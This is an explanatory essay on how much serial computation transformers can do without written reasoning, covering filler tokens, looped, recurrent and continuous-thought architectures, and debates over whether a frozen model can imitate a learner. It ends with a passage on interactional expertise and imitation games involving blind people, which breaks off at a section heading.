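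$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \big(z_k^h - \hat c_k\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the loss on the answer, $z_k^h$ is head *h*'s prediction of the column sum, and λ is the weight of the second term. The two-layer network then got 99% right. Bai and colleagues stress that it had no chain of thought to learn from, but column sums are also intermediate results, and someone who knew how to multiply had to supply them. The small networks that He and colleagues trained on the cup game similarly had to be given the correct order after every move.

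Bai and colleagues also report that a 12-layer network trained on answers alone did no better than the two-layer one, but they used 80,800 examples, a tenth as many as Deng and colleagues. Ordinary training doesn't always fail. MathGLM reached 95% on four-digit numbers without traces, and Deng and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of easier and harder problems.

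*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the relevant digits are far apart only because people write numbers on one line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights can do the multiplication by applying a local rule repeatedly. But that network has a different input and a different architecture, so its success doesn't show that a transformer would learn the task from a line of digits.

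### Filler tokens add width

A network can also do extra computation while reading or writing meaningless text. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give it more positions at which to compute. Pause tokens are special symbols that developers add to the vocabulary for the same purpose.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to decide whether any three pairs of digits in a list add up to zero in both places, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A network can use one dot to add up each combination of two items, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum. None of these additions depends on another, so the network can do them all at once.

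A small transformer with four layers solved the puzzle perfectly with filler tokens (dots), but not without them, even after five times as much training. It learned to use the dots only when trained on a mixture of dots and written traces that listed all the pairwise sums. When the traces instead chose each step based on earlier results, as people tend to do, the network didn't learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues conclude that ordinary written reasoning is poor material for teaching this skill.

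Filler tokens don't add serial depth, because the dots are the same for every question and so carry nothing from the top of the network back to the bottom. With any reasonable number of dots, one pass therefore stays in TC0, a class of shallow functions. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that transformers can compute everything in a standard version of TC0, given enough filler and numerical precision that grows with the input. If the usual conjecture is true, however, filler still doesn't let one pass solve the five-cups problem.

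Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which filler tokens such as dots made no difference to the scores of two early language models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common benchmarks. Some later models do benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that 50 filler tokens in the form of a count raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, an open model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that require adding two facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the same task from 21.1% to 24.1%. The filler had to come after the question, which makes sense because a token can't draw on text that follows it.

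### How much can current models do without writing?

The same paper compares its results with those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who measured what commercial frontier models can do without written reasoning. He used harder tasks than those in *Reading Between the Dots* and also found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of filler. The models that benefited included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so at least some recent models can use extra positions in a way that GPT-3.5 apparently couldn't.

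Open models still do poorly on tasks that need several steps in sequence when they answer without writing the steps out. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four lettered boxes while pairs of them swapped places. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, followed 24 swaps almost perfectly when it wrote down the order after each one. When it answered at once, it got 58% of the two-swap problems right, compared with 9% for the smallest Qwen3 model. With four or more swaps, even the most capable models scored about 4% when answering at once, the rate expected from guessing among the 24 possible orders.

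Xin concludes that no model of up to 14 billion weights can solve the task internally. This holds for the models as tested, but their architecture is probably not the reason. The permutations of four objects form a solvable group, so a shallow circuit can track them, and the eight-layer networks of He and colleagues tracked about 110 moves of the harder five-cup game. The models also did not use the fact that every problem had an even number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible final orders, so guessing among the rest would have scored 8%.

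Networks could be gaining depth, learning to use more of the depth they have, or both. Their depth has changed little. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which Greenblatt co-wrote, defines a version of the measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed and specifies when a token counts as readable text. Among open models, opaque serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who stated that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, though outsiders can't check this. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so a model can gain many weights without gaining depth.

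If models are getting better at answering without written steps, most of the improvement must come from better use of the layers they have. The rise from 9% to 58% on two swaps is a small example, although the larger Qwen3 models also have more layers. This kind of progress has a limit, but nobody knows how close large models are to it. The gap between Qwen3-14B and the much smaller specialised networks suggests that a good deal of depth is unused.

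### Architectures that can take more steps

Internalisation and better training use a network's spare depth but can't add more, whereas a new architecture can. The table compares these options for a five-cup game of 1,024 moves, assuming the network has learned the best method its design allows.

| Design | What it adds | What the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with an internalised trace | Nothing | Enough layers for ten rounds of pairing |
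| Filler tokens | More work in parallel | Enough layers for ten rounds of pairing |
| Written trace | One pass per token | About 1,000 tokens |
| Looped layers | Repeated use of the same layers | About ten loops |
| Continuous thoughts | Vectors fed back as input | About ten thoughts, if the vectors are large enough |
| Recurrent layers | A state that passes from token to token | Two updates for each move |

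**Looped layers.** A looped transformer runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the number of loops is fixed, it is just a deeper network with repeated weights. It gains computational power when the number of loops can grow with the input.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a computation as a graph to explain the advantage of looping over writing. Combining 1,024 moves in pairs takes 1,023 combinations, arranged in ten rounds. A written chain records one result per token, so its length depends on the number of combinations. A looped network can do all the combinations in a round at once, so it needs only one loop per round. They prove that a number of loops proportional to log *n* is enough to compute anything that threshold circuits of that depth can compute, including the five-cup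 problem. A transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens can still solve only problems in TC0.

Their proof lets the network get wider as the input grows. Svete and colleagues showed that one fixed set of weights can do the same for inputs of every length if the input includes enough filler and numerical precision grows slightly with length. The network then gets its width from the filler and its depth from looping.

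Xu and Sato also found a task for which writing works better than looping. A model that picks its tokens at random can estimate how many solutions a problem has, such as the number of ways to colour a map, by generating many samples. The looped networks in their comparison can't do this because they always give the same output for the same input. The advantage comes from the random choices, so a looped network with a source of random numbers might have it too.

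So far, the trained examples are small. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether a looped network could tell if a route connects two points in a graph. The network could handle routes of up to eight links if it had at least one loop per link, but with one loop too few it could only guess. The researchers had built in this limit by letting information cross only one link per loop. Performance on a second task is better evidence of what the network learned. Accuracy stayed above 90% on problems up to 14 steps deep and remained stable for 24 loops, although training had used between 4 and 16. The network had apparently learned a step it could keep repeating.

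**Recurrent layers.** A recurrent layer keeps a state, updates it at every token and passes it on. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-weight transformer with layers of this kind. Each one updates a table of numbers $S$ by the rule

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\big(I - 2\beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The vector $k_t$ has length 1, $v_t$ contains new information, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1. The network computes all four from the current token.

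Suppose each column of the table stands for one cup's place. If $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are close to 1, $v_t$ is zero and $k_t$ is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ for the first two columns, then

$$I - 2 k_t k_t^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the update swaps those columns. Rotating three cups takes two swaps, so a layer can follow the game with two updates per move, however long it lasts. The factor of 2 is essential, because without it an update can shrink part of the table but never swap two columns. According to Merrill and colleagues, the similar layers in Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear lack this factor.

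The matrix in each update doesn't depend on the old state, so a computer can combine updates in pairs, just as it can combine the moves of the game. This makes such layers fast to train. The number of serial steps they add is proportional only to the logarithm of the text's length, whereas in older recurrent networks every step had to wait for the one before. Merrill and colleagues proved that combining these layers with attention can express some tasks related to running code that neither kind of layer can express alone.

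Olmo Hybrid matched the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on MMLU's exam questions with 49% less training text. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 to the transformer's 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. Results on code were mixed, although the theory suggests a clear gain there. The hybrid's coding score was lower after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) and about equal after the next stage (32.9 against 32.1). These benchmarks are good evidence that the hybrid learns efficiently, but they don't isolate the ability to track a changing state, so they are only weak evidence that extra serial steps are the reason. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the puzzle and offer a theory of why greater expressive power could help on unrelated tasks.

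**Continuous thoughts.** A written token chosen from a fixed list of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits to the next pass. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", instead feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input. This vector can hold many intermediate results at once, which is why, by Xu and Sato's theorem, such networks have the same advantage as looped ones.

Unlike internalisation, this adds serial depth, because a computation can continue from one pass to the next without appearing as text. Sheffield and colleagues point in particular to "full-bandwidth" transformers, which pass vectors along throughout a text and could greatly increase that depth. They want developers to report the serial depth because people could no longer read the intermediate steps.

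Such networks are difficult to train for much the same reason as the multiplication network. *SIM-CoT* (2025) points out that Coconut's training checks only the final answer, so it does not specify what each vector should contain. *SIM-CoT* gives every continuous thought its own target, a step of a written solution, and reports that this makes training more stable. Training also requires a lot of computation. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) estimates that calculating weight changes back through ten such thoughts requires about ten times as much computation. Its method avoids this by supplying targets for the intermediate states, and was more accurate than the other wordless methods it was compared with on two-step factual questions and school arithmetic. The networks in both papers can run the steps without words, but they learned them from written traces.

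## Can a model learn how to learn by imitating a learner?

People often write about how they learn, but a language model whose weights stay frozen during a conversation seems to lack something that learning requires. It can still use information from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and it might be able to imitate a learner. A model could train on records of an agent improving at one set of tasks and then, with its weights frozen, improve at a new task in the same way.

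Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model can't in practice learn to build new knowledge by imitating a learner. He distinguishes this from keeping track of new information. His examples of building knowledge include AlphaZero, which became expert at board games by playing against itself, and a 15-year-old who grows into a world expert over twenty years. Such learners permanently change their own parameters, build new skills on earlier ones and find strategies that nobody has shown them. Byrnes doesn't think any system of notes could replace those twenty years of learning.

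### Watching a network learn Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A deep Q network learns such games by estimating $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. When a move earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, temporal-difference learning changes the weights:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta_k}(s',a') - Q_{\theta_k}(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q_{\theta_k}(s,a)$$

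Here η is a small step size, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the network predicted 5 more points, then scored 1 and now predicts another 4.8. With γ close to 1, the bracketed term is about 0.8, so the update raises the earlier estimate a little. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

In Byrnes's thought experiment, a transformer trains to predict the moves of such a network as the network improves from random play over a million updates. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays by repeatedly choosing the most likely next move. Byrnes doubts that the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played in ways the network never had, even if its context could hold every move.

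Byrnes stresses that two learning algorithms are involved, the one that trained the transformer and the teacher's own. Once its weights are frozen, the transformer has only its activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, to reproduce what the teacher achieved by changing weights. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation of the data, would eventually find the teacher's algorithm and run it, but no real computer could carry this out. Training a transformer searches only the functions that transformers can compute and settles on the closest match. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find the result of millions of weight updates is to run a program that performs them, which is no longer imitation.

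Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a subject that the model's training text covers. But he doesn't expect it to imitate how the person changes over that month, at least not in a way that extends to years spent building a field the training text doesn't contain.

### Does learning need a long chain of updates?

A learner may take many steps to reach a result that another method reaches in a few. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, fits a straight line to data by reducing the error by some fraction at each step. If it halves the error every time, it needs 15 steps to get from 1/2 of the original error to 1/65,536. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction at each step, going from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, so it needs four steps.

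*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that trained transformers do something close to this when the data are in the prompt. Each middle layer performs roughly three Newton iterations. One commenter on Byrnes's post claimed that a transformer can carry out at most about as many steps of gradient descent as it has layers. As a count of what a pass can achieve, that is too strict for this task. Byrnes himself cites an earlier experiment in which transformers with *K* simplified attention layers matched *K* steps of gradient descent, and accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. (Whether transformers really run gradient descent in their activations is disputed, and *Gradient descent in activation space* gives a sceptical reading of two papers that make the claim.)

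The shortcut works because each gradient step in linear regression transforms the error in the same way, so many steps can be combined into one, like moves in the cup game. In a deep Q network, the effect of an update depends on the current weights in a far more complicated way, and there is no obvious way to combine a million updates. The data also depend on the learner, since a player has to become fairly good before it sees the later stages of a game. An imitator that plays the game itself doesn't have to simulate how its moves affect the data, because each move changes the game and the result comes back as input. But it still has to do without the long sequence of weight changes.

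Byrnes's premise is plausible but unproven for deep Q learning, and false for learning in general. An imitator only needs to play about as well as the teacher would after more training, and the proofs about shallow circuits don't establish how much serial computation that takes.

### Linear algebra in the prompt

Byrnes makes the argument more concrete by imagining a language model that has never seen linear algebra. Developers would remove the subject, and everything that depends on it, from the training text, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. Byrnes asks whether the model could then answer difficult questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further, and strongly predicts that it couldn't.

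His reason is that the concepts are defined in terms of one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and a typical sentence in the book links one unfamiliar idea to another. The model has to work all this out within one forward pass. After each token, the next pass starts with the same weights, so the book is still unintelligible to the model, and so are its own notes. A student's brain would change as she read the same material, and after some weeks she would understand the sentences. Her notes would be of little use to her earlier self, who would still have to do the learning.

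One commenter replied that written tokens remove the limit on serial steps, since later passes can start from an explanation the model has already written. The commenter added that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, notice when one hasn't helped, and try another. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations and that the model's notes only make the textbook longer. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model with no prior exposure to the subject. He also maintains that his argument is the same whether the model has one pass or 10,000 passes with written reasoning.

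Reading notes afresh can't be a problem in itself, though. In the cup game each pass also starts afresh, and it does no harm because the latest order contains everything the next move requires. Some linear algebra works the same way. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, as in

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

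A model that can multiply and add, and has the definition in its prompt, could check this by writing 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for each row. Byrnes grants that a model can run any program by writing out the steps, even a program it doesn't understand, but he considers that trivial.

Imitating a learner by writing out its weights after every update is certainly impractical. If the teacher has a million weights and the model writes one token for each, a million updates would take a trillion tokens. The model would need a much shorter record of what it had learned, in a form that a single pass could use.

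The dispute is therefore about how much of an understanding such notes can hold. Mathematics seems a favourable case, because someone who has forgotten a theorem's proof can still use the theorem. How to recognise where a theorem applies is harder to write down. For example, if customers switch between two shops at fixed rates, the shops' long-run market shares form an eigenvector. A model trained on linear algebra may make this connection within a few layers. A model that has only the textbook would have to work it out from definitions, and nobody knows how many layers that would take or how far good notes could reduce the number.

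Byrnes offers some indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, researchers doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle with unusual private code. All this fits his view, but it would also be expected if models were simply bad at finding the relevant part of a long prompt. The commenter who defended written notes agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but found it plausible that further scaling alone would change this. They allowed that developers might need algorithms designed for continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also calls learning new fields efficiently the weakest point of language models. It adds that slow learning needn't prevent a model from reaching new insights, which models appear to have done recently.

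### A model that stops at a date

Byrnes wrote that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. One version would train a model only on text from before some date, then give it text about later ideas. For linear algebra, the cut-off would fall in the nineteenth century. Much less text survives from before then than a large model trains on, so a failure might only reflect a weak model. A more recent cut-off would avoid this problem. The *‘continual learning’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2025 paper on date-limited models, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. Testing Byrnes's prediction would also require a later idea as intricate as linear algebra, and questions that go well beyond the textbooks on that idea.

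A useful test would compare two copies of the model, one with the textbooks in its prompt and one trained further on them. Byrnes's argument implies that only the second could make progress. If both failed, frozen weights wouldn't be the explanation. Cook and colleagues tested small invented procedures and found the opposite of what he would predict for linear algebra. Models were more reliable with the instructions in the prompt than after training on them. But those procedures consisted of familiar operations and didn't require new concepts that build on one another.

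### Stored activations as temporary weights

Another reply to Byrnes questions the distinction between weights and context. A transformer doesn't process the whole text again for each new token. For every earlier position it keeps two vectors in each layer, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and developers call this store the KV cache. Leaving out some details, attention and the feedforward network treat a new vector *x* in much the same way:

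$$\text{attention: } \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\, v_j \qquad\qquad \text{feedforward: } \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

In attention, $\alpha_j(x)$ is larger when *x* matches the key $k_j$ better. In the feedforward network, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are weights. Adding a pair to the cache can therefore have an effect similar to adding a unit to the network. The commenter argued that if a model wrote a good explanation of matrices, the stored vectors at its final full stop could hold the new concept, and later passes could use it as they use a weight.

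Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) gives this some support. To save memory without losing quality, the Stanford group trains a small cache on a long text in advance, instead of filling a larger one by running the model over the text. Activations can evidently hold what training puts into them. But here an outside program does the optimising over many steps, as Byrnes would expect.

In an ordinary cache, the vectors from the lower layers contain little beyond the words themselves, and the lower layers of the next pass can't access the richer vectors from higher layers. When another commenter pointed this out, the defender of notes agreed, and relied on the written token to carry results back to the lower layers. The cache can hold a new concept in a form that works like weights, but a model with frozen weights still has to construct that form within its layers or spell it out in text.

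### Algorithm Distillation

The best-known attempt to train an imitator of learning dates from 2022. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded agents as they learned many separate tasks by reinforcement learning. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before it:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

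The history $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards on task *n* over several attempts, or episodes, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation. The researchers reasoned that, because the agents improve over time, a model can predict their next actions well only if it infers both how they currently play and how they will play once they are slightly better.

| Environment | What the agent does | How tasks differ |
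|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Chooses among 10 options, 100 times | Which options pay |
| Dark Room | Finds an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 81 goal positions |
| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17 × 17 grid, with a single reward | 289 goal positions |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Finds an invisible key, then an invisible door | 6,561 pairs of positions |
| Watermaze | Finds a hidden platform using camera images | Any position |

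After training, the transformer received new tasks with its weights frozen and its context empty. It improved with experience in all the environments, and on Key-to-Door it became nearly perfect at tasks it had mostly never seen. A model trained only on the play of finished experts usually didn't improve. When Laskin and colleagues gave the transformer a half-trained agent's play to start from in Dark Room, it improved until it was nearly optimal, while the expert-trained model stayed at about the same level.

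The transformer also learned much faster than its teacher in an experiment where the researchers kept only every tenth episode of the teacher's training records. But its final performance was slightly below the teachers'. The researchers had trained every teacher until its play converged on the best strategy, so the records already included play at least as good as the transformer's best.

### Learning to learn, or recognising the task?

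*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* proposes a simpler explanation. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is. A model could wander until an episode ends in a reward, then go straight to that place in every later episode. This requires no general method of learning. It also explains why training on expert episodes worked poorly, since they all ended in success and gave the model no example of how to respond to failure. This explanation is a conjecture, and the post doesn't test it by examining the network's internals.

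Several details in the original paper favour this explanation. The transformer has four layers, far too few to replay an agent's whole training, so it must use some substitute. A context of two to four episodes was also enough for near-optimal results. Older episodes are no longer in the context, so the model can accumulate knowledge over hundreds of episodes only through its own recent behaviour. To find a fixed goal, it needs only one earlier success in its context.

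The effect of the number of training tasks is harder to interpret. On Key-to-Door, models trained on up to 18 tasks didn't improve on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. Models trained on few tasks presumably memorised positions, while the others had to learn something that works across many tasks. That could be a way of learning, or just the rule "return to where the rewards were."

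The bandit provides the best evidence for Laskin and colleagues. In 95% of cases during training the rewards favoured odd-numbered options, and in testing they favoured even-numbered ones just as often. The transformer did nearly as well as its teacher, an algorithm called UCB, so it had not simply learned to prefer odd numbers. UCB, however, is a very shallow learner. A common version gives each option *a* the score

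$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

and picks the highest, where $\bar r_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the agent has tried it, and *t* is the total number of tries. After 54 tries, an option with an average of 0.6 from 50 tries scores about 1.0, and one with an average of 0.5 from only 4 tries scores about 1.9, so the agent explores the second. The score depends on counts and totals, which a transformer can compute in one pass without replaying the history. The transformer may well have learned a genuine learning rule here, but one that avoids the long chain of updates at issue in Byrnes's argument.

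### Later imitators

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on their past actions and observations, without changing their parameters. A model can meet that definition without imitating a learner. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action without showing it any record of an agent improving. Adapting to a new task is therefore weak evidence that a model has copied a learning process.

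According to the cautionary post on Algorithm Distillation, success at a substantially different kind of task would be convincing. Kirsch (2023) claims something like this in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. Random projections mixed up the numbers in each observation in the training records, so the model had to work out from experience what its inputs meant. The resulting agents reportedly learned robotic control problems absent from training, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

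A commenter offered this as a counterexample, but Byrnes was unconvinced because the teacher performed so badly that almost any student would look good beside it. He asked how well random actions would score. The commenter first thought one graph showed the student surpassing its teacher, then agreed that he had misread it, since the student had probably trained on later episodes that the graph left out. He also mentioned OmniRL, which adapts to unfamiliar tasks after training on computer-generated ones, but added that it doesn't beat good agents trained for a single task.

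Byrnes makes a similar complaint about *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer. None of the four learning curves he looked at shows the student doing better than the teacher did in the student's context. He even claims that nobody has demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning in the sense that matters. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances* (2025) confirms that imitators also pick up poor behaviour from the learning histories, which makes them perform worse. It addresses this by favouring histories with steady progress.

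Ordinary language models may contain pieces of a learning algorithm too. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of temporal-difference learning inside Llama 3 70B as the model worked through three tasks in its prompt. The Breakout network uses the same type of update. This finding makes learning within activations more credible, though the three tasks require far fewer than a million updates.

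### Stopping the record early

Byrnes proposed a test that would separate the two explanations. Researchers would record a teacher learning one game, stopping well before the teacher reached its best play. They would train the imitator on that record alone, freeze its weights and let it keep playing. An imitator that had learned only the teacher's strategies should level off near the teacher's skill at the end of the record, while one that had learned how the teacher improves should keep improving.

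An imitator could outscore its teacher without having learned anything about improvement. Suppose that when the record stops, the teacher picks the best move 60% of the time and otherwise moves at random. An imitator that always picks the teacher's most common move would play perfectly in those situations. A strategy that the record doesn't contain would be better evidence than the score that the imitator had learned to improve. In Breakout, a skilled player can dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The record could end before the teacher discovers this, and the researchers could then check whether the imitator digs the tunnel.

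Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers to convergence, so their experiments can't show whether an imitator would keep learning beyond what it was shown. Byrnes found it suspicious that Kirsch didn't report a test of this. One commenter tried a small, similar test, using code written by an AI model. He trained an LSTM to imitate UCB on a bandit for 50 steps and reported that it continued to learn until step 100. This informal result suggests that an imitator can apply a learning rule for longer than it has seen the rule applied. But UCB repeats one simple calculation, and it remains unknown whether an imitator could discover new strategies that depend on earlier discoveries.

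### Is the limit in imitation or in the transformer?

Several commenters thought the obstacle was the transformer's architecture rather than imitation, which Byrnes had blamed. If a forward pass is too shallow to hold a learning process, the transformer will fail whether it is trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or anything else. Byrnes's own example of an ideal imitator supports them, since it succeeds by imitation. He largely accepts this, and says his broader claim is that no training method can teach a frozen model to learn in this way.

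A recurrent network with a state of a billion numbers could in principle use them as the weights of another learner and update them at every token. Byrnes agrees that such a network is possible, but doubts that training would produce it, or that it could run without an enormous amount of extra computation. He offers no detailed argument for either doubt. In a separate exchange, he agreed that imitation could identify the right learning algorithm if programmers had already written down a family of algorithms that included it, in which case imitation would be adjusting a learner that the programmers had built.

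### Letting the weights change

The simplest way round the problem is to let the weights change. One of Byrnes's critics agrees that in-context learning won't be enough, but thinks small changes, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning, probably would be. Byrnes replies that such a system meets his definition of a real continual learner, because a program keeps updating its weights. He doubts that a closed group of language models could use this retraining to invent and absorb new concepts, but treats that as a separate question.

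Opinions differ on how hard such updating is. *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that changing weights during use usually leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier skills, and argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks in older experiments did. It says that combining notes, retrieval and occasional distillation into the weights might be enough, but that it is equally possible that something more basic has to change.

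Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI released in February 2026, makes the update very fast. LoRA is a cheap way to adjust a model. It leaves a large table of weights *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the addition needs only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Training normally finds these numbers. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to read a document and produce the addition directly. The commenter who raised Doc-to-LoRA described such hypernetworks as guessing where the first few thousand steps of training would lead.

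The commenter acknowledged that this changes the system and so doesn't refute an argument about frozen weights. But it is relevant to the textbook problem, because the model would start each new chapter with different weights, and in principle each adjustment could build on the last. Byrnes still doesn't count it as real continual learning. The hypernetwork itself is frozen and has a limited number of layers, so it faces a version of the original difficulty: it must predict the result of a long training process without carrying it out. It might do this well for new facts of a familiar kind and badly for concepts unlike any in its own training.

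Another commenter suggested training a hypernetwork on the weight changes of 10,000 deep Q networks and applying its updates repeatedly. Such a system would imitate the learner's updates rather than its moves, and each update would start from the weights the last one produced.

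## What do people learn from descriptions of a faculty they lack?

Like language models, some people come across many descriptions of processes they can't carry out. People born blind grow up hearing others talk about colour, and people who can't form mental pictures are often told to picture something. What they learn gives some idea of how much a learner can get from descriptions.

### Talking like a physicist

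In the mid-1990s the sociologist Harry Collins began spending time with gravitational-wave physicists, who use laser instruments to look for tiny distortions of space. After some years he could join in their technical arguments, although he couldn't do their work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this fluency in the language of a practice interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to carry out the practice. They claim that a person can gain interactional expertise entirely by talking with practitioners, but can't learn the practice that way.

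In 2000, Collins was fluent enough to argue a technical point with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype already had low enough noise, so a 4-kilometre detector would reach the required sensitivity through its extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large detector needed to get enough light. It hadn't, and Barish conceded that the change could introduce new noise, though only of a kind he considered routine. Collins had taken his general position from a dissenting physicist, but he still had to find the right question during the conversation. His later attempt to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, which Collins and Evans call futile, led to another dispute with the physicists.

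A version of Alan Turing's imitation game tests interactional expertise. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the judge's group and answers naturally, while the other belongs to a different group and pretends to belong to the judge's. The judge has to tell them apart. In experiments that began in 2004, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) reports that judges with normal colour vision did no better than chance. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which describes the original tests, reports that judges could identify pretenders who had not spent much time among the group they were imitating.

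Colour blindness is a fairly mild case, however. The common red-green form affects about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. People with this form confuse pairs such as red and brown or pink and grey, but they see some colours, so conversation is not their only source of information about colour.

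Collins and Evans therefore turned to people who had been blind from a very early age. They wanted to find where their boldest conjecture failed. The conjecture is that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. To their surprise, they found no such failure. Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, presumably because blind people are surrounded by sighted people's talk and few sighted people spend much time with the blind. Collins and Evans now think the conjecture needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

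Ribeiro and Lima argue that the game measures the work of the judges, not that of the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly believe colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can use this belief to catch pretenders. A judge with normal vision has rarely had reason to think about what seeing red involves and may not know what to ask. Collins and Evans accept that the judge's skill matters, but reply that the pretender must still produce plausible answers. That reply defends the claim that colour-blind people have learned a lot from conversation, but it doesn't establish that they could answer the best possible questions convincingly, as the bold conjecture requires.

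Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, changed the design to control for differences between questions. Blind and sighted people described how they think when crossing a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Judges assessed the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues also note that some participants in the earlier game with blind people had played several roles, although the analysis treated their answers as independent. The 2021 results again suggest that people acquire unspoken knowledge by spending time in a group. But because judges couldn't ask follow-up questions, the study can't show whether a more skilled judge would have identified the imitators.

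### What blind people know about colour

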